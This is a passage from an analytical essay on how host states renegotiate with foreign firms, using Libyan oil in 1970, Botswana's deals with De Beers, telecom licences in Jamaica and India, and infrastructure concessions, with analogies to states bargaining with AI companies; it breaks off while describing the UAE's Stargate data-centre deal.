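Under the old terms, Libya would have earned about $758,000 a day from 680,000 barrels a day. Under the new terms, it earned about $734,000 a day from 500,000 barrels. The higher revenue per barrel made up for nearly all the money Libya lost by cutting Occidental's production, and Libya still had the unpumped oil.

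Occidental lost less than these figures suggest, because its contracts let it charge its European customers more. A spokesman said its profits would not fall. Libya's gain came largely from people buying petrol and heating oil in Europe.

### How the majors gave way

Two weeks later the three independents in another group, Oasis, signed similar terms. Shell, which also belonged to Oasis, refused, and on 25 September Libya stopped all of Shell's share, 150,000 barrels a day. The heads of Shell and BP were ready to risk losing their Libyan concessions. They calculated that without Libyan oil the companies could still meet 85 to 90 per cent of Europe's needs for at least six months, probably without rationing.

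The American majors met in New York the same day. The CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1970) reported that the companies planned to reject parts of the Occidental settlement because they assumed Libya was bluffing. If they were wrong, Europe would lose about 1.5 million barrels a day in a market that was already short of oil.

The oil companies got no support from governments. The British Foreign Secretary, Alec Douglas-Home, found that his European counterparts would not risk an interruption in supply. The State Department's oil expert, James Akins, thought the Libyan demands were fair. His colleagues feared that European governments would buy directly from Libya, and might even take over refineries that refused to process the oil. Peter Flanigan, an adviser to President Nixon, noted that Europe and Japan would bear nearly all of the higher cost, giving American industry a competitive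 advantage. A home state may therefore have good reasons not to defend its own firms.

Socal and Texaco signed by 30 September, followed by Exxon, Mobil and BP. Shell held out until 16 October, when it decided that resisting alone was pointless. Shell could do without its Libyan oil, but its refusal did Libya little harm once the other companies had signed.

### The spread of the terms in 1971

By the end of 1970 the Gulf producers had a tax rate of 55 per cent, and Venezuela had raised its rate to 60. In December the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) adopted 55 per cent as the minimum for all its members. Libya then argued that its terms were no longer special and demanded another 50 cents a barrel, which the oilmen called leapfrogging.

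In January 1971 twenty-three companies told OPEC that they would negotiate only with all its members at once. Fifteen also signed a secret agreement to supply replacement oil to any company that Libya cut back, the help Hammer had asked Exxon for six months earlier. The common front did not last. Irwin (1971), in *Telegram From the Under Secretary of State (Irwin)*, reported that the Saudis and Iranians promised to sign a firm five-year deal and not to reopen it if other regions won better terms. The companies settled with the six Gulf states in Tehran in February.

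Libya's deputy prime minister had already dismissed the Gulf demands as below Libya's minimum. On 2 April the companies agreed in Tripoli to raise the Libyan posted price from $2.55 to $3.45 and the tax rate to 60 per cent. By the same rough calculation as before, Libya's tax was now $2.07 a barrel, up from $1.12 at the start of 1970.

### What differed between the two cases

| | Iran, 1951 | Libya, 1970 |
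|---|---|---|
| The state's demand | Ownership of the industry | A higher price and tax rate |
| Foreign producers | One | Twenty-one |
| Other oil open to the weakest firm | Kuwait and Iraq | Almost none |
| Who else could sell the oil | Very few companies | Independents and European state companies |
| Replacement supply | Complete within two years | 85 to 90 per cent of Europe's needs for six months, by the British companies' estimate |
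| The state's finances | Constant crisis | Large reserves |
| Home states | British sanctions, then a British and American coup | No support for resisting Libya |

Control over sales seems to matter most to the outcome of a seizure. Sampson thought that by 1970 the majors could no longer enforce a boycott like the Iranian one, because independents and national oil companies would have bought the oil. Libya did not fully test this in 1970, since it left the wells in the companies' hands and gave them nothing to sue over. When it nationalised BP's share at the end of 1971, BP went back to its old methods, threatening to sue any buyer and persuading a court to detain a tanker in Sicily, according to Time's *Oil*. Control from abroad over something the host needs can protect a firm's fixed assets better than a contract can, and an AI company that runs its models from home may have such control.

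Libya succeeded quickly mainly because Occidental, the weakest firm there, depended on Libyan oil. Iran had no such firm to press, since Anglo-Iranian could serve its customers from Kuwait. Once Occidental settled, every other company had to explain why it should not accept similar terms. Exxon's Jamieson could have prevented this by selling Occidental's Hammer some crude at cost, a small expense compared with higher taxes in every country where Exxon produced.

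Libya's savings also let it go without exports for longer than Iran could. The states' different demands further complicate the comparison, because companies will pay 30 cents a barrel to avoid a fight, but they have to fight and win if the state wants everything.

### Was it only a tight market?

Many observers at the time attributed Libya's success to a shortage of oil. Libya's wells were just as immovable in the mid-1960s, but the companies felt no serious threat when King Idris complained about low prices. The market had changed by 1970. In May of that year, a pipeline from Saudi Arabia to the Mediterranean broke in Syria, and the Syrians did not let it be repaired. Demand had outrun every forecast, and there were hardly any spare tankers to bring more oil round Africa from the Gulf. Resources' *OPEC victories in 1971* calls this a unique set of circumstances, but adds that the exporters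 knew how to use them.

The American ambassador in Tripoli gave much the same explanation in *Telegram From the Embassy in Libya to the Department of State* (1970). He added two factors specific to Libya, its accumulated wealth and the large, varied group of companies working there. He also noted that many officials in the producing countries had not lived through Mossadegh's failure, while most senior oil executives had. Libya's example was therefore likely to influence those officials more than Iran's.

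The spread of the terms to the Gulf states is good evidence for the market explanation. These states won higher taxes within months, although they had not cut off anyone's oil and the major oil companies dominated their production. They should have gained much less if pressing the weakest firm had been the main cause.

Still, Libya had partly caused the shortage by ordering the production cuts. Host states' terms had also been improving before there was any shortage. Petrini cites Shell's figures for the Eastern Hemisphere, where governments' income per barrel rose from 70.8 cents in 1960 to 86 cents in 1970, while the majors' fell from 56.5 cents to 32.7. Oil was plentiful for most of that decade and its price was falling. Vernon's model would predict this slow shift towards the host in a buyers' market, and a shortage cannot explain it.

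The companies probably kept negotiating because they had already sunk wells, and the shortage probably decided how much they would pay. The two cases differ in too many ways to show exactly how much each factor mattered, but Libya's later history suggests that the market mattered a great deal. The CIA's later paper *Libya* found that the country's share of non-Communist output had fallen from 9 per cent to about 3, and that other suppliers could easily replace its exports. Libya still had the wells, but Gaddafi could no longer move the world price.

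## Diamonds in Botswana: repeated renegotiation with De Beers

Botswana bargained with a single company, De Beers, for more than fifty years without seizing anything, whereas Chile nationalised its copper mines and Libya pressed its oil companies in one unusually favourable year. De Beers grew out of the South African diamond mines. At its peak, it marketed more than two-thirds of the world's rough (uncut) diamonds and largely controlled their price.

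Botswana was one of the world's poorest countries at independence in 1966. De Beers found a large diamond deposit at Orapa the following year. In 1969 it formed a joint company with the state, later known as Debswana, to mine the deposit.

| Year | What De Beers wanted | What Botswana received |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | The right to mine Orapa | 15% of the joint company |
| 1975 | Licences for more mines | 50% of the joint company |
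| 1987 | Debswana's stockpile of unsold stones | Cash, a small stake in De Beers and two seats on its board |
| 2004 | Renewal of the first licences | A larger share of total revenue |
| 2006 | A new sales agreement | A sorting company in Botswana, and stones for local cutting factories |
| 2011 | A new sales agreement | De Beers' sales operation, moved from London, and the right to sell 10% of output itself, later 25% |
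| 2025 | A new sales agreement, and licences to 2054 | The right to sell 30% of output, then 40%, and possibly 50% |

### The half share

In 1969 nobody thought Orapa especially valuable, and the government was busy with a copper and nickel project. The deposits proved larger than first estimated, and De Beers applied for licences to open more mines. Korinek (2013) writes in *Export Restrictions on Raw Materials*, an OECD paper, that the government used the licence negotiations to raise its share to half. Khama (2023), in *Inside Diamond Mining Icons*, also attributes the increase to the 1972 discovery of a much richer deposit at Jwaneng.

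De Beers had sunk money into Orapa, as Vernon's model requires. But according to Khama, it recovered the development costs of the first three mines in 17 months, so a higher state share threatened its future profits more than its original investment. Botswana could also withhold the right to mine Jwaneng. Debswana's *Our History* dates the agreement on that mine to May 1978, three years after the state got its half share. De Beers therefore knew the terms before it spent anything on construction. Jwaneng opened in 1982. In Chile, by contrast, Kennecott had held back investment for two decades.

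Botswana won these terms even though it was not the biggest producer. African Arguments' *Botswana has always driven a hard bargain with De Beers* puts its 1976 output at 2.4 million carats, against 7.0 million in South Africa and 11.8 million in Zaire, neither of which had a similar arrangement. *Botswana's Diamond Deception*, a critical report, suggests that De Beers gave up the shares to keep control of production, so that the new stones would not upset world prices. Letting a rival control a rich mine might have cost De Beers more than giving up half of Debswana.

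### Four-fifths of the profit

The state receives far more than half of Debswana's profit. The agreement is confidential, but Khama gives the division as 80.8 per cent to the state and 19.2 per cent to De Beers, and Korinek's estimate is 80 to 82 per cent. The difference comes from taxes. Botswana charges a royalty of 10 per cent on the value of diamonds, a tax on mining profits, and a 7.5 per cent tax on dividends. The percentage rate of the profits tax rises with profitability:

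rate = 70 − 1500/*x*,

where *x* is taxable income as a percentage of gross income. The law lets the government negotiate separate terms for diamonds, but industry executives told Korinek that the rates are similar in practice.

Suppose Debswana sells stones for 100 that cost 20 to mine. The royalty takes 10 and leaves a taxable income of 70. The tax rate is 70 − 1500/70, or 48.6 per cent, which takes another 34. The remaining 36 gives each owner 18, and the dividend tax takes 1.4 from De Beers. The state receives about 63 of the 80 profit, or 79 per cent, close to the reported figure. With the same taxes and only 15 per cent of the shares, it would receive 65 per cent. Taxes therefore account for most of the state's income, and the extra shares added about 15 points to its share of the profit.

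### Knowing what a stone is worth

These sums depend on Debswana's selling price, which is hard for an outsider to check. Copper has a published price, but every diamond differs in weight, colour, clarity and the cut it will allow, and Korinek writes that no two experts will value the same stone alike. De Beers owned half of Debswana and also bought its diamonds, which it valued using its Price Book, a trade secret. *Botswana's Diamond Deception* describes the government as only an auditor in this process.

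In the example above, suppose De Beers paid 90 for stones worth 100. The state would lose about 8 in royalties, taxes and dividends. De Beers would lose about 2 as a shareholder but gain 10 as the buyer. Underpricing the stones by a tenth would therefore cost the state more than two-thirds of what it gained by raising its shareholding from 15 to 50 per cent. This does not show that De Beers underpaid, but Botswana had good reason to want its own way of checking the price.

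The Botswana newspaper Mmegi reported in *Spotlight on profit split in gov't, De Beers' talks* that the talks on replacing the 2011 agreement could cover greater access to the Price Book. This demand resembles a state's request for an AI firm's data or model access more closely than any other in the older cases. De Beers could have shared the book at almost no cost, but it would have lost an advantage over its partner.

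Botswana gained some of the same knowledge in less direct ways. It appoints half of Debswana's shareholder directors, and the board decides unanimously. In the 1980s Debswana accumulated diamonds it could not sell in a weak market, and in 1987 it exchanged them for cash and shares in De Beers. Khama puts the first stake at 2.5 per cent, and it had reached 15 per cent by 2006. The two De Beers board seats that came with the shares gave the government inside information about the world diamond trade.

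The officials who used this information also did the bargaining. The committee that negotiates with mining companies includes the central bank governor, the attorney general and the top civil servants for minerals and finance, all of whom sat on Debswana's board when Korinek wrote.

### Moving the trade to Gaborone

The 2006 agreement set up the Diamond Trading Company Botswana, a sorting and valuing business that the state and De Beers own equally. De Beers paid for its building in Gaborone, which cost $82 million in 2008. According to African Arguments, the agreement moved the sorting and valuing of Debswana's stones to Botswana from London, where De Beers had been doing it. More than 99 per cent of the staff are now citizens of Botswana.

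In 2011 the government went further and got De Beers to agree to move its international sales operation from London to Gaborone. Buyers began travelling to Botswana in 2013, where they could buy stones from De Beers' mines in Canada, Namibia and South Africa as well as Botswana's own.

The same agreement gave Botswana its own sales channel, the state-owned Okavango Diamond Company. ISS Africa's *Is the Botswana–De Beers model marriage on the rocks?* reports that Okavango could at first buy 10 per cent of Debswana's output. The share had reached 25 per cent before the 2025 agreement. Okavango's sales show the government what other buyers will pay, so it can check De Beers' valuations. Okavango's record annual sales of $567 million, which Mmegi reported before the 2020 expiry, also showed that Botswana could sell a good part of its diamonds without De Beers.

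Botswana had recently learned the danger of having only one buyer. Debswana had to sell all its diamonds to De Beers' trading companies, which did not have to buy them all, partly because American and European competition law stopped De Beers from holding excess stock. When demand collapsed in 2009, Debswana stopped production for several months, cut 580 jobs and sent several thousand workers home on full pay.

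The demand for local processing has produced less. A government study in the late 1990s found that Botswana could not compete with Asia in cutting and polishing, because it lacked skills and had high labour costs and low productivity. Engineering News' *We want more* says that political pressure continued anyway, and in 2006 De Beers agreed to set aside stones for factories in Botswana.

The number of factories rose from 10 to 38 by 2023, and they bought $950 million worth of stones in 2022. Yet Korinek counted 3,500 jobs in the industry in 2013, and Khama's figure ten years later is only "over 3500". *Botswana es a gyemant* (2020), a Hungarian study, reports growing doubts that processing can create enough jobs. A host can oblige a firm to supply a local industry, but that does not make the industry competitive.

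### Why De Beers kept agreeing

De Beers came to depend on Botswana for about 70 per cent of its production by value. Anglo-Iranian could replace Iranian oil with oil from Kuwait, but De Beers had no comparable source. According to the Hungarian study, De Beers dominated the relationship in its first decades, but power moved to Botswana as the company lost its lead in the world market and relied more on Botswana's reserves.

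The government could use this dependence each time a contract expired. Mining licences last up to 25 years, and the sales agreements have been shorter. De Beers needed the government's agreement to renew them, so Botswana could ask for more without breaking any promise, much as a review clause would allow in an AI contract. Chile and Libya had to reopen deals that were still in force. Botswana's approach probably harmed its reputation less, since De Beers later expanded both Jwaneng and Orapa in the 1990s.

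Skills mattered too. Botswana had about 40 graduates at independence, and its leaders had little choice but to accept De Beers as operator. Debswana has had independent management since 1992. As in the worked example at the start, a host that can do more by itself needs a larger share to stay in the deal. Khama thinks Botswana could have learned more, because for 40 years it did little to connect its universities with De Beers' research laboratories.

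Botswana also had a good reason not to seize the mines. De Beers' control of the market kept diamond prices high, and Botswana took most of the profit on its own stones. Breaking with De Beers would have put those prices at risk.

### The agreement of 2025

Talks on replacing the 2011 agreement began in 2018, and the two sides extended the agreement several times after it expired in 2020. President Mokgweetsi Masisi campaigned on the issue and threatened to walk away, according to Rapaport's *The De Beers-Botswana Divide*. African Arguments' *Why is Botswana rethinking its deal with De Beers?* treated this as a new confrontation. A reply in the same magazine argued that only the tone was new, and the earlier rounds of negotiation support that view.

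The parties reached a provisional deal in June 2023, just before the last extension ended, and signed the final one on 25 February 2025 under a new president, Duma Boko. Mining Indaba's *Republic of Botswana and De Beers Group confirm diamond partnership* (2025) gives the main terms as a ten-year sales agreement, extendable by five years, and mining licences that run from 2029 to 2054. Okavango gets 30 per cent of Debswana's output for the first five years and 40 per cent for the next five. De Beers also agreed to create an economic development fund.

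The final terms were worse for Botswana in one respect. Reuters' *Botswana signs long-delayed diamonds deal with De Beers* (2025) reports that the provisional deal would have raised Okavango's share to 50 per cent by the end of the ten years. Under the final deal, the share reaches 50 per cent only if the parties extend the agreement. National Jeweler's *De Beers, Botswana Make New Diamond Sales Deal Official* reports that the extension depends on unpublished criteria about Botswana's participation in the industry, which De Beers expects to meet. If De Beers has to meet these criteria to get the extension, Botswana has a way to enforce its demand for local development.

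The rising share resembles the payments in Thomas and Worrall's model, where contracts pay the host more in later years to keep it in the deal. Botswana had won its earlier gains by renegotiating each time. In return for the rising share, it gave up its strongest source of pressure for a generation, since De Beers will not need another licence for these mines until 2054. The sales agreement will still expire in about 2035, or 2040 if extended.

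### A weak market and a company for sale

Botswana supplies most of De Beers' diamonds, but this gives it less bargaining power when De Beers cannot sell them. Laboratory-grown stones have taken customers from natural ones, and luxury spending in China has fallen. Mckay (2026), in *Consortium moves to finalise De Beers acquisition from Anglo American*, reports that De Beers' rough diamond prices fell 32 per cent to $105 a carat in the first half of 2026, lower than during the 2020 pandemic, and that the company lost $113 million before interest, tax and depreciation.

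Botswana is even more exposed to a poor diamond market than De Beers is. Diamonds make up about 80 per cent of its exports, according to Diamond World's *De Beers and Botswana Finalize Landmark Diamond Agreement After Years of Negotiations*, and its economy shrank in 2025. A larger sales share also leaves the state with more stones to sell in that market. De Beers has kept one advantage that grows as competition from synthetic stones increases, its technology for telling them from natural ones. An insider on the government's side told Mmegi that this technology was the company's leverage.

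Although Botswana's diamond mines cannot be moved, their foreign owner can sell its stake and leave. The mining group Anglo American put its 85 per cent of De Beers up for sale in May 2024. Bloomberg's *Anglo said to be in talks to sell De Beers* (2026) put the likely price at about $1 billion, less than half the $2.3 billion value in Anglo's accounts. Botswana, which owns the other 15 per cent, had a right of first refusal. It had chosen not to use the same right in 2011, when the Oppenheimer family sold its 40 per cent and Anglo took control. This time the government considered buying alone, with Anglo's preferred bidder or with a third party, according to Reuters' *Botswana says Anglo picks De Beers buyer* (2026).

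On 9 November 2026 Boko endorsed the Global Diamond Consortium, led by Gareth Penny, a former De Beers chief executive. Boko said Botswana would double its stake in De Beers to 30 per cent and become the largest single shareholder. At the reported price, the extra 15 percentage points would cost roughly $150 million to $180 million. Mishra (2026), in *Angola to buy 10% stake in De Beers*, reports that Angola plans to join, and Namibia is also to take part. Africa Intelligence's *Alliance takes form between Oman, Luanda and Gaborone* (2026) describes Oman as a key financial partner. Anglo said the same day that the parties were still working towards binding documents.

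If Botswana takes 30 per cent and Angola 10, up to 60 per cent is left for the consortium and Namibia. Botswana would then be the largest shareholder only if the consortium's members held their shares separately, and they could still outvote it together. The larger stake would also change Botswana's bargaining interests, because each dollar it won from De Beers through a higher price for Debswana's stones would cost it about 30 cents as a shareholder, twice as much as now. Buying the stake would put public money into the industry on which Botswana's exports already depend.

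## Telephone licences in Jamaica and India, and the record of infrastructure concessions

Copper, oil and diamonds are exported, so a host state that stops production loses export income. A telephone company mostly serves the host's own people, so a state that drove it out would cut off service to its own voters and businesses. The company is also tied to the country, because it cannot take its cables elsewhere. Jamaica and India both reopened deals with telephone companies. Jamaica got a monopoly ended ten years early, and India won a huge claim in court and then gave up part of it.

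### Jamaica's 25-year monopoly

In the 1980s Jamaica could not afford the telephone lines its people wanted. A 1983 World Bank loan restricted the country's borrowing and capital spending, so it turned to Cable and Wireless, a British company with telephone businesses across the Caribbean. In 1987 the government announced a new company, Telecommunications of Jamaica, to take over domestic and international service. The government meant to keep 40 per cent of the shares, but Cable and Wireless gained control in 1989, and the state sold its last 20 per cent in 1990.

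According to Lodge and Stirton's *Globalisation and Regulatory Autonomy in Small Developing States* (2002), the licences Jamaica issued in 1988 gave the telephone company the sole right to run the wired network for 25 years and let the company alone decide whether to extend this for another 25. The state guaranteed the company an after-tax return of 17.5 to 20 per cent a year on shareholders' money, and the minister had to adjust prices every year to provide it.

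Almost all the money for this came from foreign callers. When someone in the United States telephoned Jamaica, the American carrier paid Cable and Wireless a fee for completing the call. These fees also paid for extending the local network, which lost money.

Such terms are typical of the first stage of Vernon's model. The World Bank presented Jamaica as an example to other countries with weak civil services, reasoning that a government's promise is more believable when it writes the rules into a licence, where later governments will find them harder to change.

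But the monopoly had a weak legal basis. The government had granted it under an 1893 law that did not mention international calls or customers' own equipment, let alone data. To get a good price for the last shares in 1990, the prime minister, Michael Manley, promised to amend the law. A 1993 bill would have given the company all telecommunications traffic in and out of Jamaica, but it met so much hostility that the government shelved it.

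### How the monopoly ended

In 1998 Phillip Paulwell, the minister responsible, licensed five internet companies to use small satellite dishes. Some began to carry international calls over the internet. The calls still used Cable and Wireless's local lines but avoided its international exchange, where it made its profit. Cable and Wireless argued in court that the 1988 licences implied an exclusive right to this traffic. It also sued operators that sold calls over the internet, and lost.

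The United States, which was neither the host state nor the company's home state, probably did more damage. In 1997 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, ordered them to cut the fee they paid for a call to Jamaica from 57.5 cents a minute to 19 cents by January 2001. Cable and Wireless challenged the order in an American court and lost. At the lower fee, it would need about three times as many incoming minutes to earn the same income.

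Mobile telephony meant a second supplier could reach Jamaican customers without using the company's wires. New operators would come only if the government promised them an independent regulator and a fair connection to the existing network, so ministers had a reason to insist on both.

Jamaica had also joined the World Trade Organization's agreement on telecommunications, with Cable and Wireless's approval. Jamaica's commitment was vague and promised to honour the company's monopoly until 2013, so the agreement did not force it to open the market. Lodge and Stirton think the government used the agreement to signal its policy direction and to prepare for a confrontation with the company. A 1998 policy paper then proposed competition in mobile and data services but set no dates.

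The two sides reached a settlement on 30 September 1999. RCR Wireless, a trade magazine, reported that the government expected to open the whole market within three years, about ten years before the exclusive licence was due to expire.

Cable and Wireless bargained well over the details. The agreement included drafting instructions for the new telecommunications law, which Jamaica's parliament passed in 2000. The law temporarily barred the satellite companies from bypassing the international exchange, and every rule the new regulator made needed parliament's approval. In return the company promised 217,000 new lines. Even the guaranteed return lasted until 2001, when a cap on prices replaced it. The Office of Utilities Regulation's *Evaluation of CWJ's Tariff Application 2000/2001 and Recommendations* (2000) describes the company's June 2000 request for higher prices, made on the ground that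 it would otherwise miss its minimum return.

Some critics in Barbados and Trinidad told Lodge and Stirton that Jamaica had been "taken to the cleaners". But Trinidad refused a similar deal with its own telephone company, which was 49 per cent owned by Cable and Wireless, and that company still had its monopoly in late 2001. In Dominica, a rival called Marpin won its case against Cable and Wireless in the Privy Council, the island's highest court of appeal, but still could not get reconnected to the network. Jamaica meanwhile sold radio spectrum to two new mobile operators for $92.5 million. *Cable & Wireless ponders Caribbean fate* (Gregson, 2000) reported that several eastern Caribbean islands were planning a joint approach to the company.

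Jamaica's terms improved after the company had invested, as Vernon predicted, but because other companies had found ways to supply the same service, not because the state had learned to run a telephone network. An open-weight model similarly gives a state something to run if a frontier AI firm withdraws. In the first section's worked example, such alternatives raise *w*, what the host could earn without the firm. Sunk costs still mattered, because a company that had already built a national network had good reason to accept competition and stay.

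Jamaica's leverage explains only part of the change. Cable and Wireless's head office in London had become more interested in business customers and data than in household telephones, and giving up the monopoly freed the company from some costly obligations.

### India's unpaid licence fees

India opened its telephone market to private companies under a 1994 policy. Many of the operators were Indian, so the case is a weaker test of bargaining with foreign firms, but their networks were just as hard to move. Companies bid for regional licences by offering a fixed yearly fee, and many offered too much. Koshika Telecom's managing director told Business Standard (1999) that the company had to pay Rs 4.35 billion for three regions within four years. A court judgment on the legal database Indian Kanoon describes defaults across the country. The operators admitted that they had misjudged the size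 of the market, and asked for payment holidays, longer licences and smaller arrears.

In July 1999 the Indian government offered to replace the fixed fee with a share of each operator's revenue, provisionally 15 per cent. According to Outlook's *End Of The Licence Raj*, all the operators in a region had to accept, or the whole region would keep the fixed fee. They also had to pay their arrears, and the government would then drop its lawsuits to recover the fees. The Parliament of India's *Review of Policies Pertaining to Cellular Operators* (2000) records that 20 mobile companies and six fixed-line companies accepted. Some of them still missed the deadline for arrears, and the government extended it "as a final opportunity".

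On paper, India gave up a lot of revenue when it replaced fixed licence fees with revenue sharing. *Moving from fixed licences to revenue sharing* reports a minister's estimate that the operators would have owed Rs 584 billion in fixed fees, compared with Rs 148 billion under the new system. Government auditors had already criticised the switch in 2000. But the operators were not paying the fixed fees, and the state could probably never have collected most of the difference.

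According to eGov, an Indian magazine, the number of mobile phones in India then grew from 1.2 million in March 1999 to 305 million in August 2008, and the price of a call fell from Rs 16 a minute to Rs 1. The magazine credits the new fees for the growth, but new competitors and cheaper equipment must have helped too. By 2013 the state's share had fallen to 8 per cent. The industry's gross revenue in the year to March 2015 was Rs 2,377 billion, and 8 per cent of that, before deductions, is Rs 190 billion, which is more in one year than the Rs 148 billion in the minister's estimate.

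### The dispute over revenue

When the fee is a share of revenue, the definition of revenue matters as much as the percentage. The Indian government's draft licence counted interest, dividends and handset sales as revenue. In March 2001 the operators' association objected that interest and dividends do not come from providing telephone service. The operators accepted their licences anyway, and went to a tribunal after the government demanded unpaid fees.

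The case lasted sixteen years. The tribunal excluded many of the disputed items, but the Supreme Court of India decided for the government on almost everything in *Union of India v. Association of Unified Telecom Service Providers of India* (2019). The court called the operators' conduct "highly unfair" and upheld compound interest, a penalty of half the unpaid amount, and interest on the penalty.

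To see what this does to an old debt, suppose an operator had underpaid by 100 in 2003. The penalty makes the debt 150. At 12 per cent a year, the rate the operators had claimed on their own refunds, it grows by 2019 to

150 × 1.12¹⁶ ≈ 920.

Most of the bill therefore came from the delay. Bar & Bench, a legal news site, put the total at about Rs 920 billion. The court gave the operators three months to pay.

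### Relief for the operators, 2020 to 2026

Five days after the ruling, the operators' association asked the government for urgent help. One member, Reliance Jio, disagreed. It owed very little and would probably have gained customers if its rivals had failed.

The government soon asked the court to give the operators more time to pay, noting that several were already insolvent. In September 2020 the court allowed them to pay a tenth by March 2021 and the rest in yearly instalments until 2031. Ten months later, the Supreme Court of India refused to let officials correct even arithmetic errors in *Union of India v. Association of Unified Telecom Service Providers of India* (2021), because it wanted no more litigation about the sums.

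The government then went further than the court had, letting operators postpone payment for up to four years and pay the resulting interest in shares. By converting dues into shares in this way, it came to own 49 per cent of Vodafone Idea, the operator with the largest debt. The Pioneer's *Vodafone Idea gets Rs 26.8 crore DoT notice* (2026) puts the converted dues at more than Rs 520 billion and notes that the Birla Group, an Indian conglomerate, still manages the company.

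In 2025 the telecommunications department demanded another Rs 94.5 billion from Vodafone Idea, which went to court. In the Supreme Court of India's *Vodafone Idea Ltd. v. Union of India* (2025), the government's lawyer offered to reconsider the demand because the state now owned 49 per cent of the company and 200 million customers depended on it. The judges agreed, and a week later they let the government reassess everything Vodafone Idea owed under the 2019 ruling. On 30 April 2026 the government cut the company's frozen dues from Rs 877 billion to Rs 640 billion, according to Prokerala's *AGR dues of telcos stand at Rs 1.41 lakh crore* (2026).

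Reducing the demand from Rs 877 billion to Rs 640 billion was reasonable even for a government that cared only about money. If a failed Vodafone Idea would have paid nothing, demanding the full amount would have raised more on average only if the company was at least 73 per cent as likely to pay it as to pay the smaller sum (640/877 is 0.73). That seems doubtful for a company that had already paid part of its debts in shares. The calculation also leaves out the effect on customers, the value of the state's own shares, and the loss of competition if Bharti Airtel and Reliance Jio became the only large private networks.

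India depended on the telephone service, so it could not enforce a claim that its highest court had upheld in full. The court limited the 2025 relief to Vodafone Idea. Bharti, which owed Rs 412 billion in March 2026, could afford to pay and got only a postponement. Vodafone Idea, the weakest operator, got the best terms because the government had the most to lose from its collapse. In Libya in 1970 the weakest oil company, Occidental, was the first to give way, but Libya did not depend on Occidental for a domestic service.

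Moneycontrol Hindi's *Vodafone Idea Funding Update* (2026) reported that by November 2026, banks led by the State Bank of India were moving ahead with a proposal to provide Vodafone Idea with about Rs 350 billion.

### Who reopens infrastructure contracts

Two countries are too few to show how often a host or a firm reopens a deal. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, a World Bank study by Guasch (2004), examined 942 contracts that 17 Latin American and Caribbean countries awarded between the mid-1980s and 2000. Guasch counted a renegotiation only if the two sides made a significant change that the contract had not provided for, which excluded routine price reviews.

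| Sector | Contracts | Share renegotiated | Average years until renegotiation | Requests by the operator alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | 273 | 1.1% | – | – |
| Energy | 256 | 9.7% | – | – |
| Transport | 276 | 54.7% | 3.1 | 57% |
| Water and sanitation | 137 | 74.4% | 1.6 | 66% |
| All | 942 | 30% | 2.2 | 61% |

These contracts were supposed to run for 15 to 30 years. Operators alone made 61 per cent of the requests to renegotiate, governments alone made 26 per cent, and the two sides together made 13 per cent. If those shares apply across the whole sample, governments alone reopened about 8 per cent of all contracts and operators alone about 18 per cent.

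Renegotiation usually favoured the operators. Customer prices rose in 62 per cent of renegotiations and fell in 19 per cent. Operators got more time to make their promised investments in 69 per cent, and a longer contract in 38 per cent.

Guasch thinks many companies planned this from the start. A company covers its costs when

*PQ* − *C* = *rK*,

where *P* is the price, *Q* the quantity sold, *C* the yearly costs including tax and depreciation, *K* the capital invested and *r* the return that investors expect. Suppose a water company must invest 1,000, its investors expect 14 per cent, its yearly costs are 260 and it will sell 100 units. It needs a price of 4. If it bids 3.5, it wins the contract and earns only 90 a year instead of 140. It then points to the clause, common in these contracts, that entitles it to a fair return, and asks for a price of 4. The other bidders have gone by then,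 and the government can't easily check the company's costs.

Guasch advises governments to hold companies to their bids and let some of them leave. Few have done so. He cites a count of private infrastructure projects worldwide between 1990 and 2001, in which only 48 of 2,485 ended with the private company's exit.

### What the record does to Vernon's prediction

In Guasch's sample, the firm was more than twice as likely as the government to ask to reopen a deal, and it usually asked early, whereas Vernon expected hosts to do so. The timing suggests an explanation that still fits the logic of Vernon's model. Less than two years into a typical water contract, the company has spent little of what it promised, while the government has already handed over the pipes. The company can still threaten to withhold the rest of the investment, as Imperial Oil could when it built Cold Lake in stages.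 A state that relies on a guarantee of future data-centre capacity may face the same threat.

Governments also had reason not to press their own demands, because they were competing for investors in these years. Wint (2005), in *Has the obsolescing bargain obsolesced?*, cites a United Nations count in which 95 per cent of changes to national investment policies between 1991 and 2002 made them more open to investors.

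The low figure for telecoms is harder to interpret. Guasch attributes it partly to competition. If one telephone company threatens to leave, the government can turn to another, whereas a city usually has only one water company. This fits Jamaica's experience, where new suppliers weakened the old one. But countries mostly sold their telephone companies outright instead of granting concessions, so there were fewer contract terms to reopen. Telecoms operators also had less reason to complain. In the 1990s they earned an average of 26.8 per cent a year on their shareholders' investment, against the 14 per cent that investors required, while water companies earned 13 per cent against a required 15.5 per cent.

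The count may also miss some renegotiations. Guasch lists two Jamaican telecoms contracts and no renegotiations of either. If those contracts include the 1988 licences, he has left out the agreement that ended the monopoly, even though he counts changes to exclusive rights as renegotiations.

Governments were better protected where they had already set up a regulator. Companies and governments renegotiated 17 per cent of contracts in those cases, and 61 per cent where there was no regulator. Countries that set up regulators early may have been better run in other ways, so the regulator probably accounts for only part of the gap.

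The sample also covers too short a period to rule out Vernon's slower process. It includes only three years of a contract signed in 1997, whereas Chile took decades to move from higher taxes to nationalisation. Almost all of Argentina's concessions went into renegotiation after its currency collapsed at the end of 2001, too late for Guasch to count them.

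## The United Arab Emirates and the Stargate data centre

The Latin American governments in Guasch's study awarded concessions partly to bring in private money. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), an oil exporter, had plenty of money but could not buy many advanced AI chips because the United States restricted their export. In May 2025 the UAE agreed to host a very large data centre for American companies and to invest in data centres in the United States, and in return Washington was to allow the chip exports.

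The governments reached their agreement first, as in Ramamurti's two-tier account of bargaining. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), they agreed on a technology framework and a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The first data centre would draw 1 gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. G42, an Emirati AI firm controlled by the national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, would lead the consortium. A week later the companies announced that this first gigawatt would be Stargate UAE, a cluster that G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate.

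### What each side got

The UAE's main gain was access to chips. In late 2023 the Biden administration effectively barred Nvidia's best chips from the country, fearing they would end up in China. Chinese companies then offered Gulf states AI systems with few limits on their use, according to ECFR's *Trump's AI thaw*. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) described a draft deal that would let in 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies building data centres in the UAE would get the rest. The draft could still change, and the American rule now governing these exports contains no such number.

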